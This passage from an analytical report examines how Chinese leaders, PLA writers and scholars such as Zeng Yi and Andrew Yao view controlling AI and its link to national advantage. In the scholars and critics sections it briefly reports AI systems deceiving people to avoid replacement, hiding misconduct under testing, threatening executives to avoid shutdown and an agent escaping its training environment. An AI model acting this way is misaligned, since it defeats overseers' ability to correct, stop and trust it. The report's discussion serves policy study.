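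Another Global Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), quotes an expert who called Amodei's language "hostile" and "groundless". *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), a more careful report the paper published four days later, accepts that there are "legitimate safety concerns" about AI, but points out that the American companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing new models and preparing to sell shares. It concludes that the companies want to protect their market dominance.

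Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave the official reply, saying that AI should serve the well-being of all humanity and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development, as Anadolu Ajansı reported in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026). According to The News International, the ministry also warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. These statements criticise Amodei's motives and manner but do not argue that the most advanced AI is safe at its present pace of development.

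### Chen Yixin's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on the dangers of AI the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the article's theme as better AI governance under the new five-year plan. Chen probably did not write it as a reply, since it appeared in the CAC's journal and journals need time to edit and print. But it shows which dangers China's chief of intelligence and secret police considered most serious that month.

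Chen puts political security first among six risks. He writes that Chinese AI products had more than 500 million users by June 2026, and he fears that hostile forces will use generative AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, "directly threatening" the country's political system and ideology (translated in Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary by the financial site JRJ, lists the other five risks as cyberattacks, espionage and leaks, technological monopoly, strain on social governance, and a changed form of war.

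Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in discussing his second risk. He says they mark a new phase in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and AI systems fight each other. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. The models would worry Chen just as much if their American owners controlled them perfectly.

None of the six headings is about AI escaping its operators' control. Under espionage, Chen warns that outsiders can remotely take over the permissions of open-source agent tools nicknamed "lobster", but that is a case of one person taking control from another. If Xi's July warning had made runaway AI a leading concern of the security ministry, it would probably have its own heading. But its absence may reflect Chen's role, since a security minister naturally looks for enemies and other agencies deal with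 the safety of AI systems.

In his introduction, Chen tells readers both to seize the initiative (抢占先机) and to hold the bottom line against risk, but he does not make either depend on the other. Under the sixth risk, he writes that whoever can use algorithms to perceive more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely can seize the initiative on the battlefield, and he gives the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as his example. Here advantage depends on how well the AI performs. An army might well need to control its AI to strike precisely, but Chen does not draw that conclusion.

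### Why Beijing refused

Beijing may care less about control than about the AI race, or it may think it can control AI without slowing down and distrust the people who asked it to slow down.

Amodei's plan gave Beijing plenty of reason for distrust. It combined a joint slowdown with chip restrictions that, according to The News International, some analysts already regard as a slowdown forced on China alone. Even an equal slowdown would favor the country that is ahead. If Chinese models are six months behind American ones and both countries halve their pace, China will need twelve months to reach the current American level. In one paragraph of his July speech, Xi had also both asked for human control and objected to countries that put their own security first. A plan for control that also protected an American lead therefore included something he wanted and something he opposed.

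The US government was not offering the deal either. On 14 September, the day of the Foreign Ministry's reply, Donald Trump dismissed the calls to slow down and said he wanted to keep the American lead. Beijing would have been accepting terms from an American company when the US president had just rejected the idea.

Beijing kept working on safety while it attacked the proposal. That same day, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, which includes the warning about self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. When Xi met Trump later that month, he said AI "must be kept under human control", and the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Thorbecke writes. She has doubts about such channels because Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 balloon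 dispute.

An incident channel does not slow AI development, and neither do the monitoring and emergency response that Xi keeps asking for. Beijing may sincerely believe that these measures are enough. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia argues that China's central control over infrastructure and business may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. But believing that these measures are enough would also suit a government that cared only about the race, because it would not have to slow down.

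The stronger evidence for the race is what China offered when it could set the terms. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. China also launched a new international AI organisation there. He proposed no limit on the pace or capabilities of AI, even though there was no American plan for him to distrust. Su calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing will not put at risk after spending years narrowing the gap with the United States.

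Distrust is enough to explain why Beijing rejected this proposal, and it fits the wording of the replies, but it does not explain why Beijing suggested no slowdown of its own. The AI race, or real confidence in monitoring and emergency response, explains that better, though the public record does not show which. A Chinese regulator could make this clear by holding back a leading model until its developer had shown that people could stop it.

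## Chinese military writing on trustworthy and controllable AI

Chinese military authors come closer than the country's leaders to saying that gaining an advantage from AI depends on controlling it. Some argue that soldiers will not rely on AI they distrust, so an army with untrustworthy AI may fight less well. But these authors mostly want AI to be reliable, and few discuss systems that resist their operators. The army's newspaper has also printed a contrary argument that great powers will field risky AI because none dares to fall behind.

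### Why military journals are a good place to look

The PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization supplies modern weapons, informatization links them through information technology, and intelligentization (智能化) adds AI to handle their data and automate weapons and decisions. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a CSET study, quotes Liu and notes that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Journal articles are therefore some of the best public evidence of what PLA officers expect.

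Military authors have more reason than diplomats or regulators to treat control as a condition of advantage, because whether a weapon works affects who wins a war. A drone that doesn't follow orders may hit its own side or start a fight that its commander wanted to delay. These authors also write in Chinese for colleagues, so they have little to gain from the kind of reassurance Ding Xuexiang was offering foreigners at Davos.

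### Distrust of AI in articles from 2020 to 2022

Bresnick searched a Chinese database of academic journals, read 130 articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and focused on the 59 that discuss barriers to developing or using it. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of the remaining articles listed no affiliation.

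These authors generally expect AI to make armed forces faster and more precise, and most of them think the United States is ahead. They also distrust current AI. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang, who wrote about military communication networks in 2021, worry that people will not trust a recommendation that the system cannot explain. An officer who gets an unexplained order of battle from a machine has to either accept it blindly or work out the plan again, which wastes the time the machine saved.

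Zeng Zilin, writing in 2020 about the US Army's use of AI, is more concerned with what an enemy could do. Zeng argues that neural networks trained on too little data cope badly with new situations, and that opponents can fool them with adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. In war, an enemy deliberately looks for the unusual cases that make an unreliable system fail, which a civilian system would meet only by chance.

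Bresnick cites a 2022 article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun in a foreign policy journal, among others, for the worry that losing control of AI systems could escalate a conflict. Zhang and Du also warn that people who rely too much on these systems may get into the habit of accepting whatever the machine recommends, a loss of judgment that Wen Ping later described in *Qiushi*.

Du Jin, a legal author writing the same year about crimes involving AI weapons, argues that armies must restrict the deployment of AI because of doubts about its controllability. This makes controllability a fairly clear condition of use. Du bases the argument on the danger to society from AI that people cannot fully control, not on the risk of losing a war.

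China also finds it particularly hard to make military AI trustworthy. It has not fought a war for over four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and Li Boxia and colleagues point out that exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Others say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and that testing can itself be dangerous.

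### From distrust to defeat

Bresnick concludes from these articles that untrustworthy systems may be less effective in war, because soldiers who do not trust a system will use it badly or not at all. This connects control to advantage, a link missing from the speeches of Xi and Ding and from TC260's framework. The link holds even if no rival country is named, because an army's effectiveness only matters against an enemy.

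The link still falls short of making trustworthiness a condition of advantage. "May be less effective" describes a handicap, and an army with somewhat unreliable AI could beat an army with none. Trustworthiness also covers much more than control. Of the 20 entries in Bresnick's table of the authors' concerns, eight are about explainability and only two are about controllability. Those two are based on Du's article and another legal article, both in general academic journals. Bresnick also presents the step from distrust to poor performance as a summary of the literature and doesn't name an author who makes the whole argument.

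Chinese military theory holds that Beijing can profit from a crisis if it manages the escalation skilfully. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024) reports that most of the Chinese defence scholars it covers doubt this will work once armies use AI. Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect more "uncertainty and uncontrollability" in crises, and others write of "infinite escalation". Bresnick therefore infers that AI will make it harder for China to gain strategic advantages from a crisis.

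This makes Beijing's ability to control the crisis a condition of advantage. Keeping AI systems obedient would help, but two armies whose systems follow every order could still escalate faster than their governments can negotiate.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong see little difficulty in controlling AI because they regard present AI as a tool with no aims of its own. *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance"), their 2020 paper, describes it as processing data by explicit rules. They think its military advantage comes from efficiency and speed, and expect it to improve each weapon, let units form flexible networks without a central node, and speed up the cycle from observation to action. They conclude that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers and leaves nuclear stability unaffected.

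The strongest evidence against a belief that control is necessary for advantage is a short article on the dangers of military AI in PLA Daily (2020), the official newspaper of China's armed forces. The article says that nobody can yet guarantee that such systems are robust or predictable, but that countries will still take steps that look very risky, because AI helps them seize a strategic advantage and no great power dares to fall behind its opponent. It calls this a prisoner's dilemma (囚徒困境), in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off.

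The dilemma arises because the author assumes that unpredictable AI is both dangerous and useful for winning. If it were useless, each army would avoid it out of self-interest. The author expects human supervision to weaken greatly or even disappear as AI spreads from tactics to strategy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which emphasises speed, is the sort of behaviour the author predicted.

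### Fewer warnings in 2024 and 2025

A study for RAND, an American research organisation, found much less concern about loss of control in more recent Chinese texts. The study, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), reviewed more than 100 items from January 2024 to July 2025, drawn from 16 journals with PLA links or many PLA authors, and from newspapers and state television. Most of this material is about using AI to speed up kill chains, the steps from finding a target to destroying it. A smaller part is about supplies, transport and repairs.

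PLA writers did see weaknesses, mainly in data, people and security. There is still too little real data, especially from under water and from complex air combat. Officers need training because AI cannot take responsibility for an action, and its users have to know what to ask and when to doubt the answer. One PLA Daily contributor compared using AI to playing a violin, where the player's skill matters more than the quality of the instrument.

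Some authors fear that an enemy could use backdoors in AI systems, insert malicious code, or attack the computing centres and power plants that the systems depend on. Even without enemy interference, AI may invent facts or trap a commander in an "information cocoon", where only intelligence that fits the algorithm's patterns gets through. Some scholars worry that AI could make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them.

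Wang and colleagues found little on "uncontrolled AI agency", meaning AI that acts on its own account, or on escalation. They cannot tell why. PLA researchers may not be interested in these subjects, may discuss them only in secret journals, or may leave them to China's civilian experts, who do write about them.

The RAND team also found no article or report specifically on making military AI "politically reliable". Over the same period, civilian regulators wrote rules on AI content, including penalties for content that defames the PLA. The lack of military writing on the subject counts against the view that "controllable" mainly means political control, since one would expect the party's own army to care about that at least as much as a chatbot company does. But the team suggests that the army may simply assume its AI meets political requirements, in which case there would be little reason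 to write about it.

### How both findings can be true

*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) examines about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, 132 of which discuss military AI. Many warned that unmanned weapons could escape control and act against their operators' intentions, or that fighting could move too fast for political leaders to contain. These warnings make it less likely that the gap between 2022 and 2024 means Chinese officers stopped worrying as AI improved.

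Differences in selection explain more. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI or machine learning with certain military terms, and six of the seven combinations used "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". Such a search will mostly find writers who already think about escalation. More than half of the 130 articles did not discuss barriers, so the distrust comes from a group that Bresnick chose because its members see problems.

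The RAND team's choice of journals has the opposite effect. Its list includes *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Control Theory and Applications* and *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, where engineers publish on subjects such as drone swarms and radar signals. Engineers writing on these subjects have little reason to discuss how a war between great powers might start. None of the seven journals that appear most often in Bresnick's sample is on the RAND list.

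The two studies also examine different problems. The writers Bresnick covers ask whether a tool will work as expected in combat. "Uncontrolled agency" is about a system that pursues something its operators did not ask for. A missile seeker that mistakes a fishing boat for a destroyer is unreliable, but it has no agency. Only two of the 20 entries in Bresnick's table concern controllability, which suggests that agency was a minor subject before 2023 as well. So the studies disagree less about runaway AI than about escalation, where their selection matters most.

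Both studies have limits that affect this comparison. Bresnick does not claim that the writers influence the PLA, and warns that tighter political control may discourage criticism, which could also make problems seem rarer over time. The RAND team read only abstracts or summaries of some articles, because many journals do not put full texts online. An article whose abstract is about accuracy could easily discuss loss of control in its body. The team also could not tell which articles mattered most, because they were too new to have been cited much.

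### A PLA Daily article on artificial general intelligence

One article from the RAND period does discuss AI that people may be unable to control. PLA Daily published it on 21 January 2025, and an annotated English translation, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, appeared over a year later (Rong and Hu, 2025). Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng work at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. The article uses the English abbreviation AGI throughout, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term for "general" AI.

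Rong and Hu ask whether people could still supervise an AI more capable than themselves, and they leave the question open. They cite the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. They also cite an American wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Their article discussed loss of control in the narrow sense in the army's official newspaper eighteen months before Xi's first known use of 失控 about AI.

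However, Rong and Hu give different reasons for their statement that AI "must remain subject to human control." People might misuse AI in a moment of passion or impulse, they write, and because humans train AI, it will never be free of bias and will always need oversight. Both reasons would apply even to a perfectly obedient machine. They also want AI to be "aligned" with human values but don't explain how.

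When Rong and Hu do connect control with military advantage, they treat control as a disadvantage. They ask whether an army can give AGI the authority to fire intelligent weapons. If it cannot, they write, the deterrent effect will be "greatly diminished". If it can, people will have given machines decisions over life and death. An enemy fears a weapon more if it can fire without waiting for a human who might hesitate, so requiring human approval weakens the threat. Rong and Hu do not say which they would choose.

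The article ends with advice to embrace AGI boldly while staying cautious. It says the PLA should study AGI to avoid falling behind and strengthen oversight to avoid being caught off guard. The first priorities are learning to cooperate with AGI and guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with it. An editor, Ye Chaoyang, adds that whoever sees most clearly where the technology is going will be better placed to seize the initiative. Ye does not mention control as a source of this advantage.

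The article is weak evidence of what the PLA as a whole thinks. It appeared in the newspaper's Military Forum section, its section headings are questions, and the translator found no follow-up. PLA articles in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models. Still, the article shows that a senior military thinker could raise the possibility of uncontrollable AI to the whole army.

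### The commander's last word

PLA Daily is much more definite about a human commander's authority over AI. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from 2018 to June 2026. The number that explicitly leave the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles on AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that do this grew only from about 5 to about 6 percent.

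The usual argument for human control is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. This argument concerns accountability and would hold even if AI always made better decisions, so it does not imply that human control is necessary for winning.

A PLA Daily article on New Year's Eve 2024 went further. According to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), the article argued that human commanders can react to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses, while AI stays within preset limits and often lacks originality. It said AI should work alongside people "to optimise command effectiveness". On this view an army fights better with humans in charge, which is probably the closest the military texts come to treating human control as a condition of advantage.

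But the argument only works while AI is a worse commander than humans. Some writers in Takagi's survey already expected AI to surpass most commanders, and thought that one day only AI could defeat AI. They also expected new forms of war to make today's difficulties irrelevant, just as cars ended London's problem with horse manure. An officer who believes this has a reason to press on with AI before anyone has solved the problem of controlling it.

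Lim found that PLA Daily defends the commander in operational language more than 20 times as often as in the language of party control. This is consistent with the RAND team finding no articles on politically reliable AI. But Lim warns that operational and political concerns are hard to separate in a party army, and officers who defend the commander's authority may also be defending their own jobs.

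In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the most experienced members of the Central Military Commission. That left only Xi and a career discipline officer on a body that normally has seven members. Lim suggests that Xi may hope AI can make up for commanders he does not trust. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research institute NBR, also suggests the leadership might use AI-enabled command to overcome disloyalty. Political control of the army would then conflict with human control of its AI, because Xi could strengthen his hold over the generals by leaving more decisions to machines.

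Political control may also make the AI worse. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear in the purges may overstate their units' readiness, and command systems will use those reports as data. PLA Daily used the term "data fabrication" (数据造假) in 24 articles in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025. Lim found none that connected fabricated reports to military AI and the purges. The newspaper may be unable to print anything on the subject, in which case the lack of coverage is weak evidence of what officers believe.

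*China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the newspaper called for action against the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases. A flattering model seems obedient but can lead its commander to defeat, so this warning links AI behaviour to the outcome of a war more directly than most. The remedy is an AI that will contradict the commander, which is an unusual form of control.

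Other authors want to hand over more decisions to AI. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, August 2026) describes an article in *China Military Science*, the country's leading defence journal, by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu recommends using algorithms to draw up the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A second article in the same issue describes AI helping commanders process information and make their own plans.

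### Nuclear weapons and China's formal positions

China's clearest commitment on military AI concerns nuclear weapons. When Xi met Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

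Under the Lima commitment, neither government may leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to AI, so human control is a condition of use for this one decision. The commitment is political and has no means of verification. It is narrower than the Western commitment of 2022, which covers all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear weapons. The Lima wording would still allow AI to analyse the radar signals a president relies on when deciding whether to launch.

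The commitment binds both sides equally, so it is not a way to gain an advantage. It also doesn't address one of China's main worries. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) describes concern in China that American AI could locate Chinese nuclear launchers on land and at sea, and so threaten China's ability to strike back. Such a system would be just as threatening under complete human control. Chinese analysts also fear that AI will shorten the time for decisions and give leaders false assessments. A leader who has two minutes to decide and is relying on a false assessment has control mostly in name.

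China's position on conventional weapons is looser. In 2018 its delegates to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons supported a ban on using them, but not on developing them. They defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. Beijing could support the ban without giving anything up, because few generals would want a weapon that met the definition. To meet it, a weapon had to be lethal, work without human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

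A 2022 Chinese paper for the same talks made the condition more useful by separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. This is again a condition of use, and TC260 later wrote about a similar power to interrupt AI systems. The condition does not specify how much a person must know before the weapon fires, so an operator who can stop a drone swarm but cannot follow what it is doing would arguably satisfy it.

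In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on countries, especially the major ones, not to seek absolute military superiority through AI and to keep AI weapons under human control. Like Ding's remarks at Davos, the paper presents control and restraint as obligations that all countries owe each other. Some PLA authors, by contrast, hope to overtake the United States "on the curve."

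China has become less willing to sign joint statements on military AI. It endorsed the call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document at the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and China and the United States did not. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that by July the head of the UN's disarmament research institute was calling for pragmatic dialogue.

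That same month, as Sizov notes, Xi urged the PLA to make more use of autonomous technology and AI. He had just told the Shanghai conference that AI must always be under human control. China's formal positions allow both, since they do not otherwise limit the autonomy of a weapon that people can switch off.

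## Chinese scholars and advisers on loss of control

The Chinese scholars best known for warning about loss of control describe the danger more bluntly than Xi Jinping or TC260 do. They want AI under control for the sake of humanity, and most of them see rivalry between countries as a cause of the problem. None of the five scholars below argues that China needs control to win, though some military authors suggest that an army with untrustworthy AI will fight worse.

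| Scholar | Main posts | Official ties | Whom control is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Professor at Renmin University; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sits on a national AI governance committee | Humanity |
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua University's AI college; China's only Turing Award winner | Received a public letter of praise from Xi | Humanity |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Advises the State Council | All countries, as a shared good |
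| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | All countries, against a common threat |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | A former vice foreign minister heads the centre | Humanity, through trust between China and the United States |

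*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that academics often bring policy ideas to Chinese leaders. Governments nominated the members of the International AI Safety Report's (2025) advisory panel, and China's member was Zeng. Such posts suggest that leaders are willing to listen to these people, though not that they agree with them.

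### Why superintelligence might not stay under control

Zeng made the fullest argument in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence"), a dialogue with a commentator that People's Daily printed on 9 January 2026. He regards AGI as a tool, but says superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to a living thing. He argues that people would find its thinking hard to understand and even harder to control.

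According to Zeng, even a small difference between a superintelligence's goals and human values could end in catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the difference. He thinks such a difference is likely because models learn from the internet, where people have recorded a great deal of bad behaviour. Developers now correct models mainly through human feedback, rewarding the answers that people prefer, but Zeng expects this method to fail with superintelligence. He also cites research in which existing models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. MIRI quotes him as telling a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there is no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough".

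Zeng's long-term remedy is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own. This is not control, because a machine acting on its own morals might still refuse to shut down if it judged the order wrong, and it would then be out of control by the Tsinghua glossary's definition. Yet in July 2026 Zeng told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that people must be able to control all AI systems, according to the news site Guancha's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He does not explain in either text how the two ideas fit together.

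At the forum he also argued that nobody will ever build an AI that is mathematically safe, so people should never let AI make decisions for them. This conclusion is too strong, because nobody can prove that a human doctor is safe either, and a hospital might reasonably prefer whichever makes fewer mistakes, the doctor or the AI.

In the People's Daily dialogue, Zeng calls safety the "first principle" (第一性原理) of developing superintelligence and says developers must not weaken safeguards even if the safeguards might reduce a model's abilities. That makes safety a condition of development. Ding Xuexiang compares safety to brakes that let a driver go faster, but Zeng accepts that safety may limit capability somewhat and would rather slow down a little than rush.

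A month later, China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). They leave out the research on deceptive models and the sentence calling failed alignment and loss of control the core risk. In Chinese, Zeng says that developed countries with advanced technology have a particular duty to prevent reckless development. The English refers to all countries with advanced AI, which includes China. Chinese readers got a stronger warning about AI but a weaker demand on their own country. The stronger warning in Chinese counts against the suspicion that Chinese talk of extreme risk is mainly for foreigners.

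### Systems without guarantees

Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful "new species" and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer and colleagues). In June 2025 he predicted that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. His example was a model that tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives (Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). Deception is a particular problem for control because developers learn what a model is doing largely by questioning and watching it, so they won't correct a fault that it hides from them.

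Yao's more distinctive argument comes from his own field, theoretical computer science. He told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms (*AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about a large neural network's behavior.

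In July 2026 Yao discussed what AI provably cannot do. *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具* (胡, 2026) reports his argument that AI remains a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, however much data it learns from. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Yao also named two barriers that he said AI cannot break: an encryption method called ElGamal, and quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to protect a secret key. He considers knowing such limits essential to building "safe, controllable" governance of AI.

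If Yao is right, engineers could confine a model behind barriers it cannot break, without having to trust it. But ElGamal's security depends on an unproved mathematical assumption, and no theorem rules out a model persuading an employee to hand over the key. The halting problem also limits the people in charge, because no general method can predict everything an arbitrary program will do.

Yao said in the same talk that China may lead the world in quantum technology, and cited its satellite and ground network for quantum key distribution. He was explaining why he expects progress in quantum AI, and did not say that China has an advantage in controlling AI.

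### Control as a shared good

Xue chaired the advisory body that published China's ethical norms for AI in 2021, which already included keeping AI under human control at all times. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that calls AI safety a global public good. A public good benefits people whether or not they helped pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the cost to others. The idea supports international cooperation, but it fits poorly with the view that control gives a country an advantage, because its rivals would share the benefits. In April 2026 Xue called existing agreements on AI "fragmented and not as effective as they should be."

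Zhang and Yao founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with two Western computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In a statement that year, the participants said developers of the most advanced models should convince regulators, during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. This condition of use is much stricter than any in Chinese law.

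Zhang has also compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to have discovered uranium and radium. The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, was about attackers who use AI. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the participants' warning that groups with little technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. The warning concerns misuse rather than loss of control, but such attackers would be a common enemy for Beijing and Washington.

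Xiao argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust and cooperate to "address the existential risks of AI". On this view, control depends on relations between governments as well as on engineering. Xiao's centre has long held talks on AI and security with American think tanks. It also has contacts with the Chinese military. Scholars from the PLA's National Defense University took part in a forum at Xiao's centre in January 2026, as did CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University (CGAIG 2026).

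### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Yao and Zhang publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute in July 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* The same month, a meeting of the party's Central Committee set the goal of establishing a system to supervise AI safety. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, combined existing bodies in a network, so the government did not have to choose one group. Its members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, state-backed laboratories and two institutes under the industry ministry.

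CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Its British counterpart tests models itself, and started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In mid-2025 CnAISDA had no visible budget or staff of its own, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* called the association a loose network without a secretariat, and suggested that the government might not yet have decided on its approach to AI safety.

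Beijing also had a diplomatic reason to support the association. The other national institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a way to "take a seat at the table". Singer and colleagues agree that this was probably the government's main motive. Even so, the association let people who had publicly warned of human extinction represent the country. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

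The association's English and Chinese documents differ. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in Chinese. The Paris plan for early warning thresholds appears only in the English text, while the Chinese text mentions only early warning (预警). The Chinese version is weaker because a threshold would commit governments to deciding in advance how much danger is too much.

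Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who heads Xiao's centre, presented the association to foreigners. In an article for the launch, she argued that open AI models are easier to misuse but safer in one way, because outsiders can find their flaws. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so in this case an argument about safety does help China's position against its rivals, though it favours models that are somewhat harder to control.

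The association was still active in July 2026, when it brought more than 70 people to a closed meeting in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), a report of the event, describes CnAISDA as "representing China". At the meeting, Yao presented his team's work on automated safety testing and named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and cognitive erosion as three main risks. The second presumably means losing control of AI agents that work for long periods without supervision.

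Its influence over companies looks weak. The industry's safety commitments reappeared under its name in July 2025, but DeepSeek was absent from that round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* No Chinese company that had signed a similar international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it.

### Objections from other Chinese experts

Xiao's centre has also published a critic of this way of talking about AI. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) asks why countries sign declarations and then go straight back to competing if AI threatens everyone's survival. Dong's answer is that they also compete to define the risk. A nuclear weapon has a measurable blast, but nobody can settle whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a superintelligent takeover, so each party promotes the definition that suits it. Dong writes that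 American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" casts American companies "as both sources of danger and essential partners in control".

Dong applies the same reasoning to China, describing the "global public good" argument as a narrative that challenges Western dominance. In Dong's account, national advantage goes to whoever persuades the world to accept a definition of risk. A country could do that without being any better at controlling AI.

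A company's interest in a warning does not make the warning false, and Dong accepts that technical research and contingency plans are needed however people define the risks. The argument is also harder to apply to Zeng and Yao, who give much the same warning but have no American company to promote. Dong might reply that scientists also gain influence by warning about the dangers they study. But the incidents that TC260 listed in September 2026 make it harder for people to define the risk as they please.

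Gong Ke, a scientist and educator, objects on different grounds in Caixin's *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026). Gong reverses Zeng's priority, arguing that China cannot demand absolute safety and stop developing AI, and repeats the party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Gong recommends flexible regulation, with ethical rules built into the engineering.

Some Chinese coverage treats loss of control as a foreign problem. In October, Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, published *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026), on whether AI development needs to slow down. The article describes how an OpenAI agent escaped its training environment on 20 September. An alarm went off within 12 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but OpenAI ended the training run only after two and a half hours. Everyone the article quotes on slowing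 down comes from the American debate, and it concludes that too much attention to safety is as unwise as too little.

Chinese doubts about AI are more often about economics than loss of control. The critics in Fu's survey worry mainly about wasteful local investment, exaggerated claims for language models and lost jobs. Yao and Zeng appear only near the end, in a short passage on social risks.

### The 2024 comparison with American experts

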